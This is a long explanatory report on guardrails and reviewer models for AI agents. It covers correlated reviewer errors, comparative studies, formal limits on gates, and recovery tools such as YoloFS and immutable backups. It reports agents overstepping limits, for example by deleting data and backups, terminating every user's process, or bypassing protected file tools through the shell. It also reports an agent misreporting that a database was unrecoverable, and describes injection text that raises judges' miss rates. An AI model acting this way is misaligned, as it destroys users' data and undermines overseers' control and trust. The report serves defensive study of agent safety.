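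In a separate check of 260 proposed changes, however, the questions failed to catch 42 of the 101 that were wrong, because they covered the airline's policy and not what the particular customer wanted. As with the developer's database, an action can comply with every policy and still affect the wrong target.

### Reviewing the whole session

Some harm becomes apparent only over several steps. The data company Snowflake has built a detector that examines an agent's whole sequence of actions. The system first removes access keys and user identities from each session. A cheap model then screens every session, and a stronger one re-examines those it flags, using extra context such as the person's role and what the company has authorised.

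Snowflake ran all the tests itself, and it plans to sell the detector. In one trial, the detector ran on about 6,000 sessions from staff whose job is to attack systems. It initially found risky activity by all of them but issued no alerts once it took their authorisation into account. In another trial, on about 12,000 sessions from engineers, it flagged three people. Snowflake confirmed one case, in which an agent had terminated a process for every user of a cloud workspace. The other two had been doing ordinary development work that looked like probing a network.

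Only one of the three alarms was correct, which is tolerable with so few to check. But in the confirmed case the agent had already done the damage, and Snowflake describes alerts for security staff to investigate, so the system detects harm more than it prevents it. The number of harmful sessions it missed is also uncertain. Three other AI models reviewed every session, and people checked only those on which the models disagreed. If all three models missed the same harm, no person would have seen it.

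### When two reviewers miss the same cases

The same difficulty affects any plan to add a second reviewer. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.10 × 0.10 = 1%. If they miss exactly the same cases, both miss 10%, and the second check adds nothing. In between, with a miss rate *m* for each and a correlation ρ between their misses,

P(both miss) = *m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*).

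*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between pairs of AI models labelling texts. The nine models together were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the texts. At that correlation, two reviewers that each miss 10% of harmful actions would both miss about 4.5% of them, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. The 4.5% is only an illustration, because labelling texts is a different job from reviewing shell commands.

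A reviewer model from another company is somewhat less likely to repeat the agent's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more when two models share a developer or a base architecture. They also overlap more when both models are accurate, so the most accurate reviewers may be the least independent. Using a different kind of model doesn't solve the problem either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that decision models tend to err on the same cases as ordinary AI judges, even when the two come from different vendors.

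People and models can share blind spots too. Anthropic reports that its paid testers refused only six (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. Having these testers review the commands that auto mode allowed would have reduced the miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%. Careful reviewers would presumably have done better.

### Built-in and outside reviewers on the same tasks

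Two recent studies come close to a direct comparison. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode and four research systems from outside Anthropic on 97 office-style tasks, such as updating a rent payment after reading a landlord's notice. For each task, they generated calls that the task didn't need, such as redirecting another payment, and recorded whether each system would allow them. Their scoring counts an irreversible action that affects money or other people 27 times as much as a harmless read.

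| System | Unneeded access left open | Legitimate calls refused | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 30.1% | 1.3–2.5% | −3.4 points |
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 5.4% | −11.3 points |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 32.3% | −21.6 points |
| Progent | 10.3% | 13.3% | 0.0 points |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 29.4% | −35.1 points |

Auto mode refused the fewest legitimate calls but left about three times as much unneeded access open as the others. By comparison, a list of permitted tool names that ignored the arguments would have left 35.5% open. Claude Sonnet 5 made the judgments or wrote the policies in all five systems, so the gap comes from their design, not the model.

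The comparison is a little unfair to auto mode. The agent declined to issue some of the test calls, so Sharma and colleagues scored auto mode on fewer calls, and they did so without the earlier steps of each task. Anthropic also built auto mode to stop actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, not every action that a task doesn't need. Even so, Progent restricted access far more and completed as many tasks as an agent with no guardrail.

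In the second study, *Shall We Approve?* (2026), Wu, Chen and colleagues tested their own system, Caper. It runs each command in a copy of the workspace, gives an AI reviewer a report of what changed, and discards the changes if the reviewer rejects them. Of 682 tasks with a built-in danger, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% with six existing systems, including auto mode.

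They also ran Caper as a hook inside Claude Code, in place of the built-in reviewer. On 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a harmful tool, 6.9% ended in harm with Caper, compared with between 35.3% and 94.1% for the six existing systems. Both reviewers used the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so the difference between them probably comes from the information each received. Using that model also means that the test didn't run auto mode as Anthropic does. The researchers extended the second benchmark to test for the weakness that Caper addresses, and they ran each system only once per task.

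Caper would be little help with the developer's database. It can undo changes only within its own copy, so it cuts off the network, and the delete statement would never reach the server. The reviewer would see an attempted connection but not what the statement would delete.

Neither study includes a commercial third-party guardrail or measures accidental losses in everyday work. A public head-to-head test of that kind doesn't seem to exist.

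### What an outside supplier gains and gives up

An outside supplier can refuse actions that the agent's maker would rather let through, and one reviewer can cover agents from several makers. But the supplier may well run the same model as the agent. A buyer who wants a reviewer whose errors are independent of the agent's should ask which model judges the action and what evidence it receives. Caper's report of changed files and JevAct's programs provide evidence that a reviewer can't get by rereading the same transcript.

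An outside reviewer's main disadvantage is missing context, because a gateway often receives tool calls without the conversation behind them. When Anthropic tried giving its own reviewer only the tool calls, that version missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested. An outside reviewer with the same input would probably do the same, and its customers would be tempted to loosen it. But the harness usually lacks context too, such as the company's records of who owns a volume or who may test which systems. Snowflake found such information important for distinguishing authorised work from dangerous behaviour. A supplier connected to those records could know more than the agent's maker does.

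To get that context, the supplier has to receive transcripts, which may contain passwords and customer data. A gateway may also hold the credentials for every system the agents use. This protects the credentials from the agent but gives attackers another company to steal them from. Redaction like Snowflake's helps protect the transcripts but not the credentials, which the gateway needs in order to work.

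Agent makers and guardrail companies both have an interest in their own results. An agent's maker benefits when the agent interrupts people less, so it has an incentive to set a high threshold for interrupting. Anthropic, for example, advertises that business customers using auto mode ship about 25% more code changes. A guardrail company sells protection, so it has a reason to make threats look common. Yang reports that AgentTrust, which consults a model only when its rules leave a case unclear, judged 96.7% of 630 scenarios correctly, but he discloses that he had patched the rules before that test.

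Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to compare auto mode with Auto-review. None of 720 attempts to hijack each Claude model with planted instructions succeeded under auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol under Auto-review. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reviewers, because the models they protected also differed. With no permission checks, attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. Auto-review had the larger measured effect, reducing the success rate against Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

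A buyer can get better evidence by running both reviewers on the same recorded sessions from its own agents. A person would then label the actions the reviewers disagree on and a sample of those both allowed.

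## Which harmful actions get past a working guardrail?

A guardrail can work as designed and still let a harmful action through. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, a better reviewer model won't stop an action that never reaches the reviewer.

### Actions that never reach the check

A working guardrail can miss a harmful change that takes a route it doesn't check. In 77 of the 290 reports, agents used the command line instead of the protected file tools. The route can also be indirect. Suppose a company checks every change that an agent makes to the shared calendar, but the agent can also edit a spreadsheet of staff holidays, which an old program copies into the calendar every night. If the agent enters a holiday in the wrong week, the program will copy the mistake into the calendar unchecked.

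The usual remedy is to remove the agent's write access, so that changes have to go through the program that checks them. GitHub does this in its Agentic Workflows, which run agents on code repositories. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* explains that the agent can only submit structured requests, and a separate job with the necessary permissions carries out those that the repository's settings allow. The drawback is that the agent can do only what someone has built a job for. In Jira, a widely used issue tracker, it can create, comment on and label issues, but it can't assign them or change their status. Removing write access also protects only the systems that someone remembered to include, and in the calendar example it is easy to forget the spreadsheet.

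### Commands with hidden effects

In 52 of the 290 reports, a filter missed a command's effect. For example, programmers use the command `make clean` to delete temporary files, and each project defines which files those are. If one project's definition includes a folder where a colleague keeps hand-drawn charts, the command deletes the charts, and a filter that compares commands with a list of harmless ones lets it through.

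A guardrail can run the command in a copy of the project and examine what changed, as Caper does. This takes time and storage, and it doesn't show effects outside the copy. The company can instead replace general commands with narrow tools, such as one that deletes files only from the build folder. A check on a narrow tool is simpler and more reliable, but an engineer has to write a tool for every job, and avoiding that work is part of why agents are useful.

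### Wrong or outdated facts

*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes an insurer that requires a manager to see any account with more than $250,000 of losses in the past five years. The first document lists $210,000 of losses, so the check sends the account for an automatic quote. A second document then adds a $75,000 claim, bringing the total to $285,000. The quote goes out without a manager seeing the account, although the check applied the rule correctly to the figure it had.

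To fix this, the insurer can run the check last, recomputing every checked quantity just before the quote goes out. Kurady and colleagues object that no single check can simply move to the end, because a workflow may check several quantities that become final at different steps. Recomputing them all at the end addresses this objection, but it requires extra lookups, and a manager who approved an earlier figure may have to approve the new one.

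Other agents can also supply the check with a wrong fact. In another of their examples, the insurer escalates any account with three or more material exceptions, and an application arrives with four. One agent resolves a mismatched address, another removes a claim as a duplicate, and a third classes a discrepancy in floor area as immaterial. The check receives a count of one and doesn't escalate the account. Each decision was defensible, but together they prevented an escalation that no agent had the authority to waive.

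Kurady and colleagues want the check to recompute the count from the original documents. That works for literal duplicates, which have one correct answer. For the floor area, either the check has to repeat the agent's judgement or a person has to review the account, which uses up some of the time the agents saved. Three of the four researchers work for a vendor. Their examples are illustrations, so they don't show how often such errors occur.

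### Cases that no rule covers

A company may have rules about closing and deleting issues in its tracker but none about merging them, because the tracker had no merge tool when the company wrote the rules. If the policy layer allows whatever the rules don't mention, an agent can merge two unrelated issues. Refusing by default prevents this, but it leaves more tasks unfinished, as ActGov showed.

Some requirements are hard to turn into a rule. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) found that ordinary program checks, often as simple as validating a tool's arguments, could enforce 74% of the security and safety requirements in three benchmarks. The remaining requirements, about a quarter, include ones like "give reporters accurate advice", which a tracker can't enforce with a simple rule. The share could be quite different in a real company, since a language model wrote the policy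 for one of the benchmarks.

A model can judge the remaining requirements, but using more judges leads to more false blocks. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out that many policies with low scores can together block an action that none would block alone. Suppose 20 policies each assign an action a 3% chance of violating them. If those chances are independent, the action's chance of violating at least one policy is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%.

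### Many permitted edits that do harm together

Mistakenly closing one issue in an issue tracker does little harm, because somebody reopens it. But suppose the tracker holds 400 fault reports filed by an automatic test, and a developer asks an agent to close the ones that no longer apply. The agent starts closing the 300 whose faults did not recur last night, but it has not detected that most of the test didn't run. If it finishes, 300 unfixed faults disappear from the list the developers work from.

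A rule that checks each edit might let the agent close an issue only if it has the label "automated" and a title beginning with "[bot]". GitHub offers both filters, and all 300 reports satisfy them. GitHub also limits total edits. By default, an agent may close one issue per run, and a sample configuration raises this to 20.

| What the agent tries to close | With the rule for each edit | With a limit of 20 per run as well |
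|---|---|---|
| 12 reports of repaired faults | Closes 12 | Closes 12 |
| 300 reports of live faults | Closes 300 | Closes 20 |
| 150 reports of faults that a new release repaired | Closes 150 | Closes 20, and 130 wait |
| 15 reports of live faults | Closes 15 | Closes 15 |

The limit prevents most of the damage in the second case and none in the last. It also interrupts the legitimate clean-up after the release, because closing 150 reports takes eight runs. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* describes another limit, on how often a user can start a run, and gives five runs an hour as an example. Under both limits, the clean-up takes more than an hour, and a mistaken agent can still close 100 reports of live faults in an hour. By default, the hourly limit exempts users with write access, who are probably the most likely to start such a clean-up.

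GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* describes a similar case of blocked work. By default, an agent can change at most 100 files in one proposed code change, which stops a workflow that regenerates about 250 files. The documentation suggests raising the limit to 300. That fixes the workflow, but it also allows every later run to change up to 300 files. A one-off exception would leave the normal limit in place, but a person would have to look through the list of files first.

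This problem is older than AI agents. Red Hat noted that misconfigured rules in Bugbot, an earlier program that automatically edited its bug tracker, could "run away" and change many bugs before anyone corrected them. A limit on changes per run works well against such a sudden burst, but it might not have stopped the agent in Fedora's tracker, which made its edits over at least two weeks.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) calls a violation "cumulative" if a check can recognise it only by relating the proposed action to earlier events. Counting actions is enough only when they matter about equally. If an agent may spend $100 on one purchase and $250 in a day, three purchases of $90 break the daily limit, so the guardrail has to add up the amounts. To limit deletions, emails and purchases together, it needs some common measure of harm.

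*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) proposes that a guardrail estimate the loss that would remain after any recovery and charge it to a budget shared by all the agents. In a simulation, 50 purchasing agents could each place orders of up to $50,000, and the company could tolerate $250,000 of unrecovered loss. A price alert led many of them to buy at once. When the guardrail only checked orders individually, losses exceeded the tolerance in all 300 runs and averaged 2.4 times that amount. With a thousand agents, losses reached 48 times the tolerance. The shared budget kept losses within the tolerance in every run.

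The budget held up legitimate work. It admitted only 14% of the purchases in the burst, and once it was spent, ordinary purchases had to wait until the next period. A wrong fact can also defeat a limit on totals as easily as it defeats a rule about a single action, because the limit depends on correct estimates. When charges were half what they should have been, losses exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs. When the price alert also made purchases harder to recover, losses exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs, although the ledger still showed the company within its budget.

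*CASEL* (2026) keeps a similar running total within one agent's task. Its proof that expected harm stays within the budget requires every estimate to be at least as high as the true expected harm. Estimates that are correct on average don't satisfy that condition, because some are too low. Deliberately high estimates satisfy it, but they use up the budget sooner and stop more work.

### Permitted actions that the user didn't want

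The secretary of a sports club asks an agent to "remind everyone who hasn't paid", but forgets to mention that six honorary members never pay. The agent emails every member without a payment on record, including those six. It has permission to email all of them, and the message is correct.

No rule about email would have caught this. A reviewer model might have, if it had the membership list and detected that the instruction was ambiguous, but models aren't reliable at this. Auto mode missed 81% of unauthorised actions in the test that placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side. It would be better for the agent to show the secretary the recipients before it sends anything. This takes her time and only works if she reads the names, which she is less likely to do if the agent shows her a list for every email.

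### What a guardrail can guarantee

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) asks which policies the best possible guardrail could enforce. In Ray's model, an agent proposes actions one at a time, each with a type and some data, such as "close issue 214". A guardrail, which Ray calls a gate, receives the actions that have already taken effect, the proposed action, and a judge's answers to questions such as "does this email contain personal data?" The gate then allows, blocks or replaces the proposed action. It has to decide before the action takes effect, and it can't undo an action afterwards.

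A policy *P* is the set of action sequences that are acceptable. A gate is sound if it never lets the agent's actions break *P*, and transparent if it never blocks or changes an action in a sequence that complies with *P*. A gate can be sound by blocking everything or transparent by allowing everything, but it is difficult to make one that is both.

Ray uses "certified" in two senses. One is a guarantee that covers every possible sequence of actions if the judge's answers are always right. The other is a statistical limit on the chance of harm, which holds if future harmful actions resemble the examples used to tune the gate. Neither means the agent is safe in general. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), which is about what models write rather than what they do, argues that people are therefore responsible for the remaining risk, with or without a guardrail.

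#### The theorems

If the judge is always right, a gate can be sound and transparent exactly when two conditions hold: every violation becomes certain at a definite point in the sequence, and the gate's rule language can recognise that point. The rule "Close no more than 20 issues a day" meets both conditions, because the twenty-first closure breaks it and a gate can count closures.

The rule "Every closed issue eventually gets an explanation" fails the first condition. After any closure, the explanation might still come tomorrow, so the agent has never definitely broken the rule. If the gate allows the closure, the explanation may never come, but blocking it could interfere with an agent that would have explained. Ray's own example is a payment that needs a later confirmation.

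In classical theory, a program can get around this by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives, then releasing both. Ray's gate can't delay an action and carry it out later, so the practical remedy is to change the policy to require the explanation before the closure. GitHub lets an agent make one request run only if an earlier one succeeded. However, it doesn't undo the first request if the second fails, so an issue may end up with an explanation for a closure that never happened.

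Real judges allow some harmful actions and block some harmless ones. Let β be the miss rate, the share of harmful actions that the gate allows, and let roc(β) be the lowest false-block rate that any rule could achieve at that miss rate with the information available. Ray proves that no combination of rules or models can do better than roc(β) with the same information. Additional information can lower roc(β), which is a reason to get better evidence before adding a second judge.

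Small miss rates add up over a long task. If an agent proposes *H* harmful actions and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

*R* = 1 − (1 − β)^*H*.

In the severe case where every step is harmful, *R* is about 64% with β = 5% and *H* = 20. If each of the 20 steps has only a 1% chance of being harmful, *R* falls to about 1%.

The statistical certificate limits the chance that a harmful action gets through during a task. To keep that chance below δ over a task of *H* steps, a company can tune the gate to miss at most δ/*H* of harmful actions. The limit holds on average over many tasks and many tunings. For δ = 5% and *H* = 20, the gate may miss only 0.25% of harmful actions. Under Ray's tuning method, a company needs at least 399 known harmful examples to reach that figure without blocking everything, and few companies will have that many. Tuning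 on whole tasks avoids dividing by *H*, but then the company needs a representative set of them.

An attacker can weaken the certificate by changing the text that the judge reads. If this raises the miss rate at each step by at most η, the limit on the chance of harm over *H* steps rises from δ to δ + *H*η. With an η of 2%, a 5% limit rises to 45% over 20 steps. A company can compensate with a stricter gate, but only if it has a reliable upper limit for η that is below δ/*H*.

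Blocking an action also changes what the agent does next. Ray constructs two systems that behave identically without a gate and have equally accurate judges, but after a block, one stops and the other proposes a new violation. Sessions recorded without the gate therefore can't establish how well it will work in use. A buyer can use recordings to compare which actions two reviewers would block, but has to run the reviewers live to find out what the agents do afterwards.

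The last theorems are about whether a program can check the rules themselves. If rules can use two counters that go up and down and can test whether each is at zero, no program can always determine whether a set of rules will ever block anything. A program can always determine this in a less expressive rule language, where counters only go up and rules compare them with fixed limits. The limit on closures can be written in this simpler language, with a new counter for each day, so a company can check it for mistakes before using it.

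#### The experiments

Ray's experiments illustrate the theorems but don't prove them. In one, 23 judges scored 132 instructions, 35 of which were attackers' goals. With a target miss rate of 5%, the tuning method made every judge block everything, because there were too few harmful examples. With a target of 10%, one of the better judges missed about 1% of the harmful instructions but blocked 78% of the legitimate ones. The judges received the instructions without the surrounding session, so they might do better in a real product.

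Adding a short fixed text to the judge's input raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of eleven judges. In another test, Ray paired identical actions and changed only whether the instruction came from the user or from an untrusted source. A judge that ignored the source would score 50%. A judge with 3 billion parameters scored 56%, and one with 7 billion scored 97%.

Ray then ran an agent live on 949 tasks that included attacks:

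| Gate | Successful attacks | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | None | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 30 | 12% | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 4 | 78% | 18.0% |

The drop from 45 to 30 could be due to chance, but the drop to four almost certainly isn't. The judge that prevented most attacks was the worse of the two at recognising who had given an instruction. It prevented them by blocking nearly everything. In a separate set of 389 paired runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without this gate and five succeeded only with it. Ray takes those five as evidence that blocking changed what the agent did next.

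### False blocks and the off switch

Few people would keep a gate that blocks 78% of calls, and even much lower rates can annoy them. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a guardrail that catches 90% of harmful actions and falsely blocks 2% of legitimate ones will block about 21 of every 1,000 actions. About 20 of those will be legitimate, so a user would be right to conclude that most of its blocks are mistakes.

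Users may turn the guardrail off, as some developers did with Claude Code's approval prompts. If a guardrail that catches 90% of harmful actions is turned off in a quarter of sessions, and harm is equally likely in all of them, it catches only 67.5% overall. A weaker guardrail that catches 70% but stays on in every session would stop slightly more.

The remedy is to remove the most common false blocks. Anthropic lets an organisation list the code repositories, storage areas and web domains it trusts, so that auto mode's reviewer stops blocking routine internal work. But this also makes the reviewer more likely to let an agent overwrite data in a trusted storage area, which may hold the only copy. The organisation can keep a separate rule against deletion there, which Claude Code applies before the reviewer, but someone then has to maintain both the rules and the list of trusted resources.

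### Delays

A check can take very little computing time. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's ledger took 2.6 microseconds to reserve and confirm a charge, though it ran in memory on one machine, without the storage a real product would need. Longer delays are often deliberate. GitHub waits 10 seconds between assigning tasks to one agent and the next, and users can't turn this off. Assigning five agents takes about 40 seconds, but assigning 100 would take more than 16 minutes.

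Waiting for a person takes even longer, and the facts behind a decision can change in the meantime. If a reviewer approves the closure of an issue on Friday and the agent closes it on Monday, someone may have reported the same fault again over the weekend. The guardrail can repeat the check just before it acts, but any change then sends the request back to the reviewer. GitHub's *Example*, a guide to automated repository maintenance, recommends matching the number of automated changes to the time people have to review them. Some maintainers who received too many changes ran the automation less often instead of switching it off. The agent did less work, but they presumably read more of what it proposed.

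### When the guardrail is down

If the guardrail stops responding, a company can block every action that needs a check or let them through unchecked. Claude Code mostly blocks them. According to Anthropic's error reference, an action doesn't run if the reviewer model is overloaded or returns an answer that the harness can't read, and the agent usually tries again. Reading, searching and editing inside the project continue, because the reviewer never checks them. If the session is too long for the reviewer to read, Claude Code asks the user, or ends the run if nobody is there to ask. If Anthropic has turned auto mode off on its servers, new sessions start with manual approval.

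When the reviewer is down, blocking actions delays work, and asking the user to approve them brings back the problem of people who don't read the requests. Allowing every action can be worse, depending on what the agents do. Suppose the agents propose 500 actions that need review during an hour-long outage. If one in 1,000 is harmful and the reviewer normally catches 90% of those, allowing everything lets through an extra 0.45 harmful actions on average. If each causes $20,000 in damage, the expected loss is $9,000, probably more than an hour of delayed work costs a small team. At $500 each, the expected loss is $225, and stopping the agents may not be worthwhile.

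One setting for all actions is therefore a poor choice. A company can let agents continue drafts and other easily corrected work while deletions and payments wait. To do this, it has to sort the actions beforehand with rules that don't depend on the failed reviewer, and those rules can contain mistakes. It can also pay for a backup reviewer, preferably from another provider, since two reviewers that use the same company's model may fail in the same outage.

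## What can be undone after an agent has acted?

When a harmful action gets past every check, the owner's options depend mostly on what someone saved before it ran. The action can't be reversed if nobody recorded what it changed. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, reports that rollback is the rarest capability in the systems it covers, and that the ability to undo effects on outside systems is rarer still.

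### Five ways to recover

"Undo" can refer to five mechanisms. Staging holds changes apart from the real data until someone accepts them. A snapshot saves the state of a system at one moment. A database transaction groups changes so that either all of them take effect or none does. A separate backup is a copy kept elsewhere under different credentials. Compensation is a new action that makes up for an old one, such as a refund after a mistaken charge.

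| | What must exist beforehand | Who can trigger recovery | What the owner loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staging | A separate place for the agent's changes | Whoever reviews the changes | The agent's good changes too, if the reviewer rejects everything |
| Snapshot | A copy of the earlier state | Anyone with the right to restore it | Everything written since the snapshot, if the whole system goes back |
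| Database transaction | The database's record of uncommitted changes | The program that opened the transaction, until it commits | Every change in the transaction |
| Separate backup | A copy that the agent's credential can't delete | Whoever administers the backups | Writes since the last backup, and the time the restore takes |
| Compensation | Details of the original action, such as the payment number and amount | Anyone allowed to take the new action | Whatever the new action can't repair |

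The agent that caused the damage is a poor choice to repair it. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly retells a case from a post that has since disappeared. A user asked Google's agent Gemini CLI to move his files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked, and each move then destroyed a file. When the user asked it to reverse the move, the agent looked for the files in the folder that had never existed. Replit's agent made a different mistake when it wrongly told Lemkin that his database could not be recovered.

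### How YoloFS holds changes back

After studying the 290 reports, Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem for agents that combines staging with snapshots. (A filesystem is the part of an operating system that stores and finds files.) YoloFS sits between the agent's commands and the user's ordinary files, so it handles a deletion the same way whether it comes from a Python script or a delete command.

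If the agent overwrites `budget.csv` and deletes `notes.txt`, YoloFS copies `budget.csv` to a separate store, lets the agent write to the copy, and marks `notes.txt` as absent. Both files on the real disk stay unchanged, but the agent's later commands run as if `budget.csv` had been overwritten and `notes.txt` deleted. YoloFS keeps a map that links each path to a staged copy, an original file or nothing, and logs every change to the map in a journal.

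At the end of the session, the user gets a list of the files the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed. The user can then commit the changes to the real disk, discard them or leave them staged. The agent can't commit its own changes.

By default, YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what that command changed. The snapshot is only a marker in the journal. If the agent changes a staged file again after the marker, YoloFS writes to a new copy, so the earlier version survives. The agent can return to any marker. YoloFS keeps the changes the agent abandons, so the agent can reverse a mistaken return and the user can still find out what went wrong.

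None of this can undo a read. Once an agent has read a private key, discarding its changes leaves the key exposed. YoloFS therefore lets the user set access to particular files to allow, deny, read-only, ask, or ask before writing. A folder's setting covers everything inside it unless a more specific one overrides it. If the user doesn't answer a request in time, YoloFS refuses access. In the malicious build described earlier, the script would stop when it tried to read the private key, and YoloFS would ask the user about the key. That question is much easier to answer than one about an ordinary build command.

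### What the tests of YoloFS found

Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command does hidden damage, such as a code checker that deletes source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code did the damage in ten tasks and asked the user before proceeding in the eleventh. With YoloFS, Claude Code recognised the damage in eight tasks and went back to the preceding snapshot, although nobody had told it to check for damage.

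In the remaining three tasks, the agent accepted the damage as normal. A deployment script had copied the source folder and then deleted the original, an installer had overwritten two configuration files, and a repair tool had reset some settings. YoloFS kept these changes staged, so the real files were unharmed in all 11 tasks.

However, no user reviewed the three sets of changes in the test. Someone who trusted the agent's judgement of the deployment script would have committed the deletion. Staging still needs human approval, but only once, at the end, when the user sees the effects instead of the commands.

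The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to notice. In a separate speed test on the Linux kernel's code, a session ended with more than 100,000 files to commit. That added only 3.5 seconds, but no person could check the list file by file.

The researchers also ran 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying a file. Claude Code completed 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it. With YoloFS, its requests to the user fell from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. Codex completed every task, also averaging 0.4 requests per task. The test program approved every request, so these figures measure interruptions, not the quality of anyone's decisions.

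YoloFS covers only files on Linux. It wouldn't have protected Shumer's Mac, and it can't hold back a delete statement sent to a database server or a request to a cloud service like Railway. Zhong and colleagues leave databases, web applications and cloud services to other tools.

Simpler tools for restoring files have more gaps. Many developers rely on Git, but it doesn't track files outside the project, and it stores its history in a folder that the agent can delete. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, saves a checkpoint before it edits a file or runs a command from a list of destructive ones, and the user can restore the checkpoint by typing `/rollback`. A script that deletes files some other way presumably wouldn't trigger a checkpoint. Hermes also keeps its checkpoints in the user's home directory, so an error like Sol's could delete them too.

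### A deletion at 14:50

Suppose a theatre's ticket database takes a snapshot at 14:00. At 14:50, an agent meant to clear out abandoned orders deletes all 120 bookings for Saturday's performance. The booking system automatically emails the 120 customers to say their tickets are cancelled. By the time staff notice at 15:20, the theatre has resold three of the seats because they appeared to be free.

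The staff have three ways to restore the data. They can return the whole database to 14:00. They can load the snapshot as a second database and copy only Saturday's bookings back. Or, if the database keeps a log of every change, they can replay the log on the second database up to just before 14:50 and then copy Saturday's bookings back.

| | Whole database back to 14:00 | Copy Saturday from the snapshot | Replay the log, then copy Saturday |
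|---|---|---|---|
| 112 Saturday bookings made before 14:00 | Restored | Restored | Restored |
| 8 Saturday bookings made from 14:00 to 14:50 | Missing | Missing | Restored |
| 20 bookings for other nights, 14:00 to 14:50 | Erased | Kept | Kept |
| 10 bookings for other nights, 14:50 to 15:20 | Erased | Kept | Kept |
| 3 seats sold again after the deletion | New sales erased | Two customers per seat | Two customers per seat |
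| 120 cancellation emails | Still sent | Still sent | Still sent |

Restoring the whole database to 14:00 erases 33 bookings that the agent never touched. Those customers have paid, and the theatre would have no record of them when they arrived. Copying Saturday's bookings back avoids this, and replaying the log also recovers the last eight. But someone still has to decide who gets each of the three seats, because two customers bought each one in good faith.

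The longer an agent's mistake goes unnoticed, the more valid work a full restore would erase. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested this on small text files that someone else had edited after the agent. Restoring the whole file erased the later edit in all eight cases. They also tried a merge, which compares the original file, the agent's version and the current one. It removed the agent's change and kept the later edit in the four cases where the two were in different paragraphs. In the other four, both edits had changed the same line, and the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

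No restore can recall the emails. The theatre can send a correction, but some customers may already have made other plans for Saturday. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing undo by its consequences, because reverting a file on one machine doesn't retract a release that other people have downloaded.

If the agent had also pasted the database password into a message to an outside contractor, the theatre would have to change the password, because restoring the database would not remove it from the contractor's inbox. The theatre would also have to check the password again after the restore, because a restore that includes the database's accounts can bring the leaked password back into use.

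### Undoing a transaction

The theatre could have reversed the deletion completely if the agent had run it in a transaction and had not yet committed it. Committing makes the changes permanent. Until then, the program that opened the transaction can cancel it, and other users normally don't see the changes.

Agents' tools often commit changes too soon for a rollback to undo them. Waghmare and Sufi tested an MCP tool for SQLite, a widely used database, and found that it commits each update before reporting back to the agent.

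They got better results by saving the old value first and writing a reverse update that runs only if nobody has changed the value since. For a booking that an agent wrongly moved from seat C4 to D9, it would look like this:

```
UPDATE bookings
SET    seat = 'C4'     -- the value before the agent's change
WHERE  id = 118
  AND  seat = 'D9'     -- the value the agent wrote
```

If the customer has since moved to F2, the last condition fails and the update does nothing. In the researchers' tests, such updates restored the saved value when later edits affected other rows, and kept the later value when those edits affected the same row. The researchers made one change at a time, so the tests don't show what happens when two people write at the same moment.

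Some researchers want to treat an agent's whole task as a transaction. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines one as a series of steps that commits only if the result meets the task's conditions. Otherwise, the system rolls the steps back or compensates for them.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes local changes in a shadow copy and holds outgoing messages in an outbox. At the end of the task, it checks the changes and messages together, then either applies the changes and sends the messages or discards both. This can catch harm that no single step reveals. In one of the paper's examples, an agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares to post the summary to a chat channel. Each step is reasonable, but together they could leak the key.

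In 45 risky workflows, Cordon stopped every violation before it took effect, while versions of existing defences stopped 14. The researchers built those versions from the defences' general designs, so the comparison doesn't show how well the commercial products would do.

If the agent needs a customer's reply before it can continue, Cordon has to release the email from the outbox. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the system can no longer roll back a message once it is released.

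### Backups that the agent can't delete

At PocketOS, the request that deleted the data also made the attached backups inaccessible to the customer. A backup that the agent's credential can delete still helps if a disk fails, but it doesn't protect against the agent. An agent that wrongly concludes a database is obsolete may delete the backups for the same reason.

Snowflake's *When Your AI Agent Has a Bad Day* (2026) makes this argument to promote the company's own unalterable backups, which became generally available in December 2025. The argument is still correct, because an agent needs broad permissions to be useful, and any backups those permissions cover are exposed to the same errors.

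The protection comes from an optional setting called a retention lock. According to Snowflake's *Backups for disaster recovery and immutable storage*, no user can delete a locked backup before it expires, not even the account's top administrator. Nobody, including Snowflake's support staff, can shorten the period or remove the lock. Without the lock, a user with the right permissions can delete backups by hand. A buyer therefore needs to check that the lock is on, not only that backups exist.

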